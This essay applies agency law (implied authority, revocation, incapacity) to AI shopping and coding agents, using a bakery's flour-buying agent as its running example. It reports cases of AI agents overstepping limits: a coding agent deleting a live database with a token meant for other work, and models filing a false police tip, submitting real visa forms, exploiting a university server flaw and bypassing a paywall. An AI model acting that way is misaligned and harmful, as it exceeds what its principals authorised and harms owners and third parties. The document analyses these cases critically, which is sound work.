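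The agent can propose an order, but a separate service decides whether it goes ahead. That service compares the order with the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the seller's site, including whether anyone can undo it. Each comparison produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the service applies the strictest. The owner can approve an order if the verdict is "review", but approval under the owner's rules cannot permit an order that the delegation rules out. The service then signs a receipt that records which version of each document it applied. The receipt would be very useful to a court that needed to establish what the owner had authorised at a particular time.

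The design handles several drafting problems well. The standing delegation includes an expiry date, so nobody can forget to add one. The owner signs each version of the rules, so it is clear who may change them. A change made at noon applies to the 12:30 run without new setup. A stolen copy of a task delegation soon becomes useless, although credentials elsewhere may still work after a revocation.

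It does not automatically add up the spending. Each run's task delegation could authorize another $2,000 order, so some part of the system has to keep a total across runs. Kaul and colleagues also concede that the checks are only as good as the rules the owner writes, and that an agent with another route to the supplier can bypass them.

Nobody has yet shown how well AgentBound works. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark that would measure, among other things, how often the system decides correctly and what share of forbidden actions it fails to stop. They report no results but promise them in a later release.

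### Signed payment mandates

AgentBound's checks protect the owner, but a supplier or bank may want its own proof of what the owner allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides that proof through a mandate. This is a digital document that the user signs cryptographically, so others can verify who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The first version of AP2 had an "intent mandate" for purchases made while the user is away. It had fields for the permitted sellers and products, whether the goods must be refundable, whether the user must confirm the final basket, and when the mandate expires. The seller and expiry fields cover two of the terms missing from OpenClaw's template, counterparties and duration. There was no separate field for a maximum price, so a ceiling of $2,000 had to go into a plain-English description of the purchase, which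 the agent drafted and the user confirmed.

A computer can check an expiry time exactly, but someone has to interpret a description. The user's signature proves that the user agreed to "flour for the bakery, at a reasonable price", but it doesn't settle whether $1,900 for a pallet of organic spelt fits that description, any more than it would on paper.

A signed spending limit also works only if someone tracks the total spent. Suppose the bakery's agent shows all three suppliers the same valid mandate with a $6,000 monthly limit, then orders $6,000 of flour from each of them over several orders in one month. The bakery owes $18,000, but no supplier notices a problem because each sees only its own sales. To prevent this, one party that sees every order, most likely the payment provider, has to keep a running total and refuse any order that would take it over the limit.

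### Permission that belongs to someone else

A grant can give the agent only authority the owner has. The bakery owner can authorise the agent to spend the bakery's money, but whether software may log in to a supplier's website is partly up to the supplier. Amazon has spent a year in court over that issue.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The AI company Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in Assistant that can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that it could not tell the Assistant from a human customer. Its lawyer sent Perplexity a letter in October 2025 (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and in November Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and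 a similar California statute.

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a website can shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords. The court treated continued access after a written demand to stop as unauthorised. In March 2026, a district court followed that approach and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial.

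The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, was therefore accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals.

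This is the tool view of AI agents again, and here it protected the tool's developer. But the ruling depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the browser runs on the customer's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, and those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court limited its holding to the facts before it, so the ruling may not cover a bakery owner's agent that has its own browser on a developer's cloud computer, as OpenAI's dots do.

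In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so the ruling does not give users a right to send agents wherever they like. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves. If the user is the one accessing the site, any breach of its terms is also the user's.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider and lost on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop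 there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

An agent like the bakery's does for one customer what that customer could do by hand. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's cooperation. The comparison is weakened by the fact that delivery apps recruit restaurants to build their own businesses.

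In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue against Amazon's position on that distinction. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges that the account holder already has. The user can revoke this authority, and the proxy acts under the user's identity and cannot exceed the user's permissions. Their main argument is that if a platform can exclude agents whenever it likes, users and developers will invest too little in them, because the platform can wait until the work is done and then demand a share of the value or shut the agents out.

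Zhang and Xu also oppose leaving the decision entirely to users, because an agent's developer does not bear all the costs of overloaded servers or leaked data. They favour certification, which would give a protected right of access to agents that meet verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation, an audit trail and respect for traffic limits. Platforms could still refuse any other agent. In their simulations, certification does better than control by the platform or the user alone. The simulations use assumed values, as they acknowledge, so the results illustrate the argument but are not evidence about Amazon.

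The proposal's most important gap for someone writing a grant is that the right extends only as far as the user's existing contractual permissions, and the platform writes the contract. Amazon can argue that its customers never had permission to use an unidentified agent, so they cannot delegate it. For certification to work, a legislature or a court would have to stop platforms from banning an agent merely because it is automated. The Ninth Circuit showed some sympathy for the proposal's aim, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", but it left the contracts unchanged.

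For now, naming a supplier in the grant does not entitle the agent to use that supplier's website. The owner should read the terms of all three suppliers and get written consent from any that restrict automated ordering. The agent should also identify itself as AI when it orders. One of OpenClaw's sample standing orders, for social media posts, includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". An owner who copied that rule into a standing order for buying flour could put the bakery in breach of contract from the agent's first purchase.

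## Judging an act the grant did not mention: implied authority

No grant describes every act a job involves. The bakery owner's instructions cover suppliers and spending, but an agent that buys flour also has to choose a delivery slot, pick a sack size, and accept the supplier's terms of sale. Most such choices are plainly part of the job, but some, such as joining a supplier's discount plan, could commit the owner to something they never considered.

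Section 2.02 of the Restatement is the American test for acts the grant did not mention. A legal agent has actual authority for acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want "when the agent determines how to act", so a court disregards anything learned later.

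If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs, even if the words could mean something else. If the agent doesn't know, the court considers how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an online textbook, gives the example of someone told to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console.

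In practice, the test comes down to five questions, best taken in this order:

1. What did the principal say? A clear permission or ban usually settles the matter, because nobody can reasonably infer permission for something the principal has forbidden.
2. What was the principal trying to achieve? An act that does nothing for that aim is not incidental to it.
3. What did the agent know about the principal's wishes? A remark in last month's email can rule out an act that the instructions seem to allow.
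4. What do people in the trade usually do? A principal who hires a buyer normally expects the buyer to work as other buyers do.
5. Could the agent have asked? The easier it was to ask, the harder it is to defend a guess.

Custom matters because it is part of the context, and asking the principal matters because a reasonable person in serious doubt would ask, although section 2.02 mentions neither. For software, "what the agent knew" has to mean the information available in the run, and the test is what a reasonable human buyer with that information would have believed.

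Better communications have made it harder to excuse an agent who doesn't ask. English law has long let a carrier sell someone else's cargo in an emergency, but only if the carrier could not get the owner's instructions. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes and the railway company sold them locally before they rotted. The company lost in court because it could have contacted the owner first. An AI agent can message its owner at any hour, but the owner won't reply while asleep.

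### Required steps and optional extras

Buying online involves accepting terms, and an agent that can place an order can also click "I agree." A nursing home case shows how courts distinguish the terms an agent may accept from those it may not.

In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises* (2009), reprinted in Open Casebook, Frank Koricic had signed his elderly mother's medical papers for years with her consent. When she entered a nursing home in Omaha, an employee took him to the office, where he signed a set of documents without reading them. One was an agreement to take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court. Signing it was not a condition of admission, as stated at the top. After his mother died, he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to hold her estate to the agreement.

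Nebraska's Supreme Court held that a son had authority to sign the papers required for his mother's admission to a nursing home, because she had agreed to enter the home and had left the paperwork to him. He had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement, because she could have moved in without it and it gave up her right to a jury trial.

The same distinction applies at a supplier's checkout. If the website won't take an order until the customer accepts its standard terms, the bakery's agent may accept them, since it cannot buy flour there otherwise. A box offering 5% off for a monthly subscription is optional, and the agent should leave it unticked. Compulsory terms with an unusual clause are harder to judge. The court in *Koricic* relied both on the agreement being optional and on what the son's signature would give up, so a clause tying the bakery to one supplier for two years might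 lie outside the agent's authority even if nobody could order without accepting it.

An agent can also accept terms by an act that looks routine. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that the authority covers nothing else. A cheque from a magazine has a line printed on the back under which endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager has authority to deposit the cheque, but not to release the photographer's claims.

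### How far discretion goes

Even the widest grants of authority have limits. In a 2014 essay, DeMott imagines a principal who gives an agent $100,000 to spend on animals for a menagerie "as you see fit". The agent may therefore choose the animals, and the principal cannot disown a purchase of cobras merely because zebras would have been better.

The result changes if the agent knew that the principal did not want venomous snakes. "As you see fit" could still be read to include cobras, but the agent knows the principal did not mean that, and under section 2.02 the known meaning prevails. DeMott also considers an agent who departs from a known preference with good intentions, perhaps sincerely believing that cobras would draw bigger crowds. The agent may put that argument to the principal, but has no authority to act on it without the principal's agreement. The bakery's agent could make the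 same mistake by buying organic flour, believing it is better for customers, after the owner had written in an email that they won't pay for it.

A stated limit also restricts the authority an agent can infer. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a principal who wants a document to arrive by ten the next morning and allows the agent to spend up to $100. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent with reason to doubt the Postal Service can choose UPS, because the principal left that choice open and both prices are within the limit. Riedl and Desai conclude that an agent that spent $150 would have to pay the $50 difference.

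The $50 is a simplification, since what an agent owes depends on the loss and on whether the principal has to pay the courier at all. But the example is right about authority, because the agent cannot treat a $100 limit as a $150 limit, however much the principal cares about punctuality. If the only service that could deliver by ten cost $150, the agent could not satisfy both instructions or tell from them whether the time or the price matters more, so a reasonable agent would phone the principal.

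### When silence widens authority

A principal can widen an agent's authority without saying anything. The American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement treats a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts as a sign that the agent may perform similar acts in future. A human buyer for the bakery might sometimes choose $30 express delivery when stock was low. If the owner saw the charge on five invoices and paid each one without comment, the buyer could reasonably believe that the owner accepted express delivery in those circumstances.

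A principal who acquiesces in an agent's acts authorises only similar acts. In *Koricic*, the trial court found that a son who had signed his mother's medical forms for years could also sign the arbitration agreement. The Supreme Court called that finding clearly erroneous. By the same reasoning, a principal who let an agent order five express deliveries would not have authorised it to sign a year's contract with a courier.

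Silence is also weak evidence of approval unless the principal knows what happened and has a chance to object. An owner who never reads the agent's logs has not approved what is in them, and a buyer who knew that nobody read the reports could not treat the lack of complaints as consent. This seems to reward neglect, because an owner who reads less counts as having tolerated less.

In practice, an owner gains little by not looking. An owner who asks for a weekly summary and then ignores it has reason to know what it contains, and a reasonable person in the agent's position could take months of silence as acceptance. An owner who checks the invoices before paying them knows about the charges without opening a log. Automatic payment is weaker evidence of knowledge because the money leaves the account whether or not anyone has looked. The supplier sees a customer that always pays, and may acquire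 its own rights against the owner. If nobody notices that the agent has departed from the grant, it can do so again at the next run.

A software agent may have no record of what its owner tolerated. If each run starts without any history, the agent has no basis for inferring consent from the last five deliveries. An agent that keeps notes might write "owner accepts express delivery" in its memory file after sending one report that the owner never read, and every later run would start from that note. The note records the agent's own inference, but the owner has conveyed nothing to support it. The owner can prevent both problems by stating in the grant that only a written change from the owner widens the agent's authority. Even then, a court might find that an owner who knowingly paid for express delivery for a year had agreed to it by conduct.

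### Why technical access is not authority

Under the law of agency, an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal conveyed to the agent. A cleaner who is given a key to the storeroom to clean it, for example, has no authority to sell the flour inside. A computer system, by contrast, generally treats a valid credential as permission to do whatever that credential allows.

Giving an agent access is conduct that can convey what the owner wants. An owner who opens a trade account for the agent and supplies the password has shown that the agent may buy there. But this holds only if the owner knew what the credential could do and supplied it for the work in question. A broad default setting, like the bank's $5,000 card limit, is weak evidence of what the owner wanted. If the agent finds a credential that nobody gave it, the fact that the credential works is no evidence of the owner's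 wishes.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent had the access to do this but not the authority. It was Cursor, a programming tool, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used a token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

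The volume held customers' live data, and deleting it took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old. Railway later recovered the missing data, according to its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Its standing rules forbade destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. A principal who sets that rule obviously would not want the agent to erase a database on its own initiative, even if the rule, read literally, does not cover a request to a hosting company. The agent was trying to get past a login problem in a test system, which rarely requires deleting stored data.

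The best argument for the agent, that it had mistaken the volume for test data, fails because the agent had not checked what the volume contained. Programmers often discard and rebuild test systems, and a reasonable mistake does not remove authority. But this mistake was unreasonable, because checking would have been easy, the possible harm was enormous, and the agent could have asked the people it was working for. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed, and that it should have asked first or found a solution that destroyed nothing. That statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the other facts are enough to show that the mistake was unreasonable.

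Abdelwahab writes that "the request was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honoured any other program's request. This explains why the deletion went through, but doesn't show whether Crane had authorised it. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. On either account, nobody at PocketOS had decided that an agent should be able to delete the company's data.

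Anthropic had seen similar behaviour when its own staff used the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's findings that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission and showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". Knowing that an agent tends to do something does not authorise it, just as hiring a clerk with a record of theft does not authorise the clerk to steal. That knowledge may matter more when a court decides who should bear the loss.

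### Real websites in Anthropic's October report

Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer in the cases it disclosed on October 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four categories: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but some of them test the wording of section 2.02 better than the PocketOS deletion does.

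The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report in detail, the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form and submitted a message about having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty, which was consistent with the ban on personal data.

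A reasonable person would consider what the bans in the instructions were for, as well as what they listed. Together, the bans indicate that Anthropic wanted the model to practise on real pages without affecting the people behind them, and a false witness statement in a murder case plainly affects them. If the bans were read only as a complete list of what was forbidden, the tip would count as authorised, since tasks on web pages often involve a form, if only a search box. Even then, a principal could not have authorised the tip if it broke the law, because, as Riedl and Desai point out, a principal's authority never overrides the law. If nobody was available to ask during an automated test, the model should have chosen a different task.

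In another case, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after the practice environments failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). They sent one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the government had processed none of them when the problem came to light. The exercise used a practice site, which showed that nobody wanted a real application. Filing on the live site after the practice site failed therefore could not serve the exercise's aim.

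A third incident shows the limits of the word "necessary" in section 2.02. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Section 2.02 covers necessary acts only as the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes. Even if the intrusion was the only way to finish the analysis, and so necessary in the ordinary sense, that would not be enough to give the agent authority, because almost any researcher would prefer an unfinished analysis to a break-in at a university.

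In the fee case, the agent's implied authority depends on what it had been asked to get. A researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee. This appears to be the incident that Georgia officials and Anthropic later confirmed. In Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson describes the model's job as pulling public data and says that it requested the token "without being asked to". The data were total vote counts, which anyone could buy.

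The researcher's request for data did not imply permission to avoid paying for it. It may not have implied permission to pay either, as nobody seems to have given the model a budget. The sensible response was to report that the data cost money and let the researcher decide. If the run included information about the fee, one could not defend the model by arguing that the website invited visitors in by issuing them tokens, though a researcher who came across such a site without that information might honestly believe the data was free.

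Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company uses the word when Claude finds a way past an obstacle to its task rather than giving up. Such an agent treats the goal as if it were the whole grant of authority. A reasonable agent would give the obstacle more weight, because an obstacle is often the best available evidence of what someone does not want.

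### Implied authority and value alignment

Computer scientists also face the problem of instructions that leave things out. They often describe an agent's goal as an objective function, a rule for scoring outcomes. For any realistic task, nobody can write one that excludes every bad way of scoring well. Value alignment is the attempt to make a model act on what people mean and care about, including what they did not say. Riedl and Desai compare it to implied authority because both fill the gap between an instruction and the behaviour the person wanted.

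The comparison works well for ordinary errands. In one example, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Someone who sends an agent for eggs implicitly wants a good price, and both a lawyer and an engineer would look for that wish in the context. Both would struggle after an outbreak of bird flu, when the agent has to choose between paying a very high price and going without eggs.

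In 2025, Riedl and Desai expected alignment training to make serious accidents increasingly unlikely when the user's purpose was innocent. They treated as speculative the fear that an agent might do something like call in a bomb threat to get a student out of class, and they expected login and payment checks to prevent such acts. The false murder tip closely resembles that example. They had acknowledged that harm could occur where a website requires no identification, and the model could leave the name blank on the police form. In October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training is not yet sufficient by itself, at least in the short term.

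An agent perfectly aligned in this general sense could still exceed its authority. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which means much the same thing for every user, whereas authority depends on the wishes of one principal. An agent that buys rye flour for a bakery that makes only white bread may be trying to help, and it harms nobody and tells no lie, but the purchase is unauthorised if the owner never wanted rye.

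Loyalty is a larger gap. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an agent to buy a record player for less than $500. The agent finds two sellers of the same model and chooses the more expensive one because that seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values in the model's training. The purchase is within the price limit, and many people would call it admirable. But the user paid extra for the agent's values and may never learn that a cheaper offer existed. A human buyer who did this without permission would have broken the duty of loyalty. The case is worse if the agent's developer has a deal with the more expensive seller, but the animal-cruelty version is more revealing because the fault comes from alignment training that worked as the developer intended.

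Training models to be loyal, as Riedl and Desai propose, would help with the record player only if the company training them were willing to put the user's interests above its own. Agency law deals with such conflicts by penalizing disloyal agents, and training has no real equivalent to that penalty.

Value alignment also has no settled duty to ask. Developers can train models to check with the user, and many do, but how often a model asks is partly a commercial choice, because people abandon assistants that constantly interrupt them. The developer sets that tendency for millions of users at once, whereas in agency law the need to ask depends on the particular act, including how doubtful it is, how much harm it could do and how long an answer would take. A coding agent's habit of not asking is convenient when it renames a test file but dangerous when it deletes a storage volume.

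### A substitute for the bakery's usual flour

At 2:30 on a Thursday morning, the bakery's agent finds that all three suppliers have sold out of the owner's usual strong white flour. The first offers another brand of strong white flour, which would add $40 to the order. The second has only plain flour, which contains less protein and makes a flatter loaf. The third has a bread mix that contains soya. The bakery has enough flour for two days, and every option is within the spending limits.

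Buying the other brand of flour is the easy case. The owner asked the agent to keep "flour" in stock so that the bakery could keep making bread, and didn't name a brand. If competent buyers for bakeries usually switch between brands of the same grade, the agent has implied authority to do so. That would change if the agent's files included an email from the owner complaining that this brand had ruined a batch of sourdough. The agent would then know that the owner did not mean this flour, just as the menagerie's buyer knew about the snakes.

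Plain flour also fits the word "flour", but it is poorly suited to a bakery that sells bread, so the agent should ask before buying it. If the shop mostly sold cakes, plain flour might be the better choice, so the agent needs to check what the bakery makes. The soya mix is the worst option because soya is a common allergen, and a customer could become seriously ill if the bakery used the mix without changing its labels. No reasonable buyer would assume that the owner had left that choice open.

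With two days' flour in the storeroom, the agent loses almost nothing by messaging the owner and waiting. A baker who gets up at four would see the message after at most three more runs. If the storeroom were nearly empty and the suppliers stopped taking that day's orders at three, the agent would have good reason to buy the other brand immediately. It still wouldn't have authority to buy plain flour that the bakery couldn't use for bread. It could reserve some if the supplier allowed free cancellation, because the owner could still decide whether to buy it.

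The order form may also have a pre-ticked box that lets the supplier replace any missing item with something similar. If the agent leaves it ticked and the flour is missing, the supplier chooses the replacement and may pick one that has been selling slowly. The box is optional, like the arbitration agreement in *Koricic*, so the agent should untick it unless the owner has agreed to substitutions.

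If the agent buys the other brand, and the owner notices the new name on the sacks, bakes with the flour and doesn't complain, the agent has a stronger case for buying that brand the next time the usual one runs out, but it still has no authority to buy the plain flour.

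## Telling when changed circumstances have ended authority

Authority can end without anyone withdrawing it. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a legal agent loses actual authority once events occur from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer agree to the act.

Suppose the bakery employs a human buyer, and a fire destroys the ovens on Sunday night. The owner is too busy to call. If the buyer hears about the fire on the radio but still orders the usual flour on Monday, he has no authority, because no sensible person would think the owner still wanted it. If the buyer had no way of knowing about the fire, he still has authority, and the owner must pay for the flour. The word "should" also covers a buyer who walked past the burnt-out shop and never thought about what it meant for the flour.

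A change can end only part of the authority. If the fire had destroyed only the equipment for rye bread, the buyer would no longer be authorized to order rye flour but could still order white flour.

### Why the principal's present wishes count

Section 3.09 fits the definition of actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes at the time of action. DeMott defends this focus on present wishes in the 2014 essay with the hypothetical menagerie. A principal stays in control throughout the relationship and can give new instructions at any time. The original instructions are therefore evidence of what the principal wants, and that evidence weakens as the facts change.

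A contract is different. If the owner agreed in January to buy 100 sacks a month for a year, the supplier has planned around that promise, so an owner who wants less flour in June has to negotiate, and a court will interpret the contract by what its words meant when both sides agreed to them. A will also fixes its author's wishes at an earlier date, because the author is dead by the time anyone carries it out and cannot explain or revise it. The bakery owner is alive and has promised the buyer nothing about how much flour to order, so there is no reason to hold the owner to last year's instructions.

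An owner's unspoken wishes still do not change the agent's authority. If an owner privately decides on Tuesday to give up rye bread, the buyer is still authorized to order it on Wednesday.

### When changed facts seem to widen authority

New facts can also suggest that the principal now wants something the instructions forbid. DeMott's example is the instruction "Buy no more horses". Suppose the owner of a riding school gave this instruction because the stable was full, and the agent knew the reason. A month later, the owner sells half the horses and takes bookings for twice as many riders. The reason for the ban is gone, and a reasonable agent might well conclude that the owner would now welcome another horse.

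That conclusion is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of the reason. If the owner had also been running out of money, the empty stalls would not have supported it, and the agent would have spent money the school did not have.

DeMott also uses the example of a military patrol, where a wrong guess can be fatal. The patrol has orders to stay on the near side of a river. It finds that the enemy has left the far bank, and crossing would let it take a hill that the commander badly wants. The commander doesn't know the enemy has left, but may have ordered an artillery strike on the far bank for that evening, which the patrol doesn't know about. If the radio works, the patrol should check with the commander before crossing.

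AI agents do not reliably ask in such cases. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, includes two attempts by the model Grok to divide $10,105.91 between a customer's operating account and a loan. The split depended on a payroll figure the customer had not yet given. In one attempt, Grok asked for the figure, learned it was $6,000, and divided the money correctly. In the other, it noted that the figure was missing, put the whole sum into the operating account, and offered to change this later.

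A software agent should stop if the facts suggest that its owner no longer wants an act, but if they suggest that the owner now wants something forbidden, it should only ask. The law does not make this distinction, but it is sensible for software because a missed order is usually easier to put right than an unwanted one.

### Death and loss of capacity

The Restatement has separate rules for a principal who dies or loses the capacity to make decisions. Under section 3.07, an individual principal's death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. If the bakery owner dies at noon and the buyer orders flour at one, before anyone has reported the death, the buyer still has authority and the owner's estate must pay for the flour.

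Section 3.08 sets a stricter test for loss of capacity. The authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. This makes sense because most incapacity is brief. An owner under anaesthetic for three hours cannot make decisions but would not want the buyer to stop work.

An owner can also plan for permanent incapacity. Section 3.08 allows a written instrument to keep an agent's authority in force after the principal loses capacity, or to make it begin then. The usual instrument is a durable power of attorney, which might let the owner's sister run the bakery's finances. A standing order in OpenClaw that calls the agent's authority "permanent" is a poor substitute because it does not mention incapacity and, on the prevailing view, software cannot hold such a power. The sister could hold the power and supervise the software.

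If the bakery is a company, the company is the principal, so the owner's death or illness does not in itself end the buyer's authority. Unless other law provides otherwise, the authority ends when the company begins a process that will close it down. Section 3.07 does not make this depend on notice.

### What the software fails to notice

A human buyer learns a lot by chance, such as by seeing that the shop is dark or hearing from a driver that the owner is in hospital. The bakery's AI agent has only a stock record, some supplier websites and perhaps an inbox. If the ovens burn down and nobody emails about it, the agent will see nothing unusual on its next run.

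The agent's instructions are unlikely to help, because people often leave them unchanged after writing them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined the files that programmers write to guide coding agents, and 40.4% of those in its maintenance sample had only one recorded change. Some of those files may never have needed another, but a bakery owner is unlikely to be more diligent about updates than a programmer.

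An agent may keep using an older memory even after it receives news of a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this problem. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two statements do not contradict each other, but an assistant that then suggests cycling to work this week has missed the obvious implication that the user probably can't cycle. *STALE* used 400 such scenarios, with the two statements hidden among long stretches of unrelated conversation.

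The best of the existing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right response 55.2% of the time. Its score depended heavily on how the researchers put the question. When both statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, it was right 92% of the time if the researchers asked outright whether the old statement still held, but only 30% if they assumed it did, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. In cases like the broken leg, where a change in one fact undermines a different one, the figures were 69% and 14%.

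A standing instruction resembles the kind of question these models handled worst. "Keep both shops in flour" assumes there are two shops, and the program repeats it at every run. The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better, but an owner should not rely on the model to challenge an instruction the owner has left in place.

Better record-keeping is not enough. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system gave the agent the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that identifies which older memories new information undermines as soon as that information arrives. With the same small model, this raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68%. For the bakery, that would mean reviewing the flour instructions when the email about the fire arrives, instead of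 relying on the model to connect the two at 2:30 a.m. The software should mark old facts as out of date but keep them, because it needs last month's price to detect that this month's has doubled.

### Authorization decay

The agent can also assume it still has permission because its password still works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous. This can happen when the task is finished, the user changes the instructions, the data become more sensitive, or something corrupts the information the agent works from.

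Many systems try to limit the problem with tokens that expire. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token's lifetime can differ from the task's. A token can outlast the task, leaving the agent with access it no longer has a reason to use. It can also expire halfway through the task, and the system may then issue a new one without anyone considering whether the work should continue. The researchers propose that the system also track when a person last approved the task, how far the work has got and how many actions the agent has taken, since an action that was proper as the first step may be improper as the fiftieth.

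The idea of decay overlaps with section 3.09 but is broader. A court applying section 3.09 looks for circumstances that would change a reasonable agent's mind about what the principal wants. The fiftieth step of a task may be exactly what the principal wants, and the passage of time alone proves little. Decay is best understood as a reason to check whether the authority has ended under section 3.09.

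### An owner who cannot revoke

Revocation protects only a principal who is able to revoke. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that today's permission systems assume such a person is always present. Those systems cope reasonably well with a clear event, such as an employee's departure, because somebody in the organisation can cancel the access. They cope badly when an owner's memory is slowly failing, because no single event triggers revocation and the only person entitled to stop the agent may not realise that it needs stopping.

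Bucci and colleagues therefore want systems to check the owner's condition when the agent acts. They distinguish five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. If the owner is temporarily unavailable, for example on a flight, the agent carries on. If the owner becomes unresponsive, control passes to someone the owner chose earlier. The system would infer the state from signs such as whether the owner replies and whether their behaviour has changed.

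The most troubling part of the proposal is the impaired state, in which the system stops accepting new instructions as authoritative. This could protect a confused owner from a fraudster, but it could also lock out a competent owner who has started working odd hours. Section 3.08 requires permanent incapacity or a court's finding before authority ends for this reason, and software that studies someone's typing habits can't establish either. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that who should have the power to decide remains an open question. In the meantime, an agent that detects possible impairment could still obey any instruction to spend less or stop, and require a second person's confirmation only for instructions that give it more power.

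### Ending a permission with its task

Some changes are predictable enough for a system to handle automatically. The most common is that the job is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent permission for one part of a task and removes it when that part is finished.

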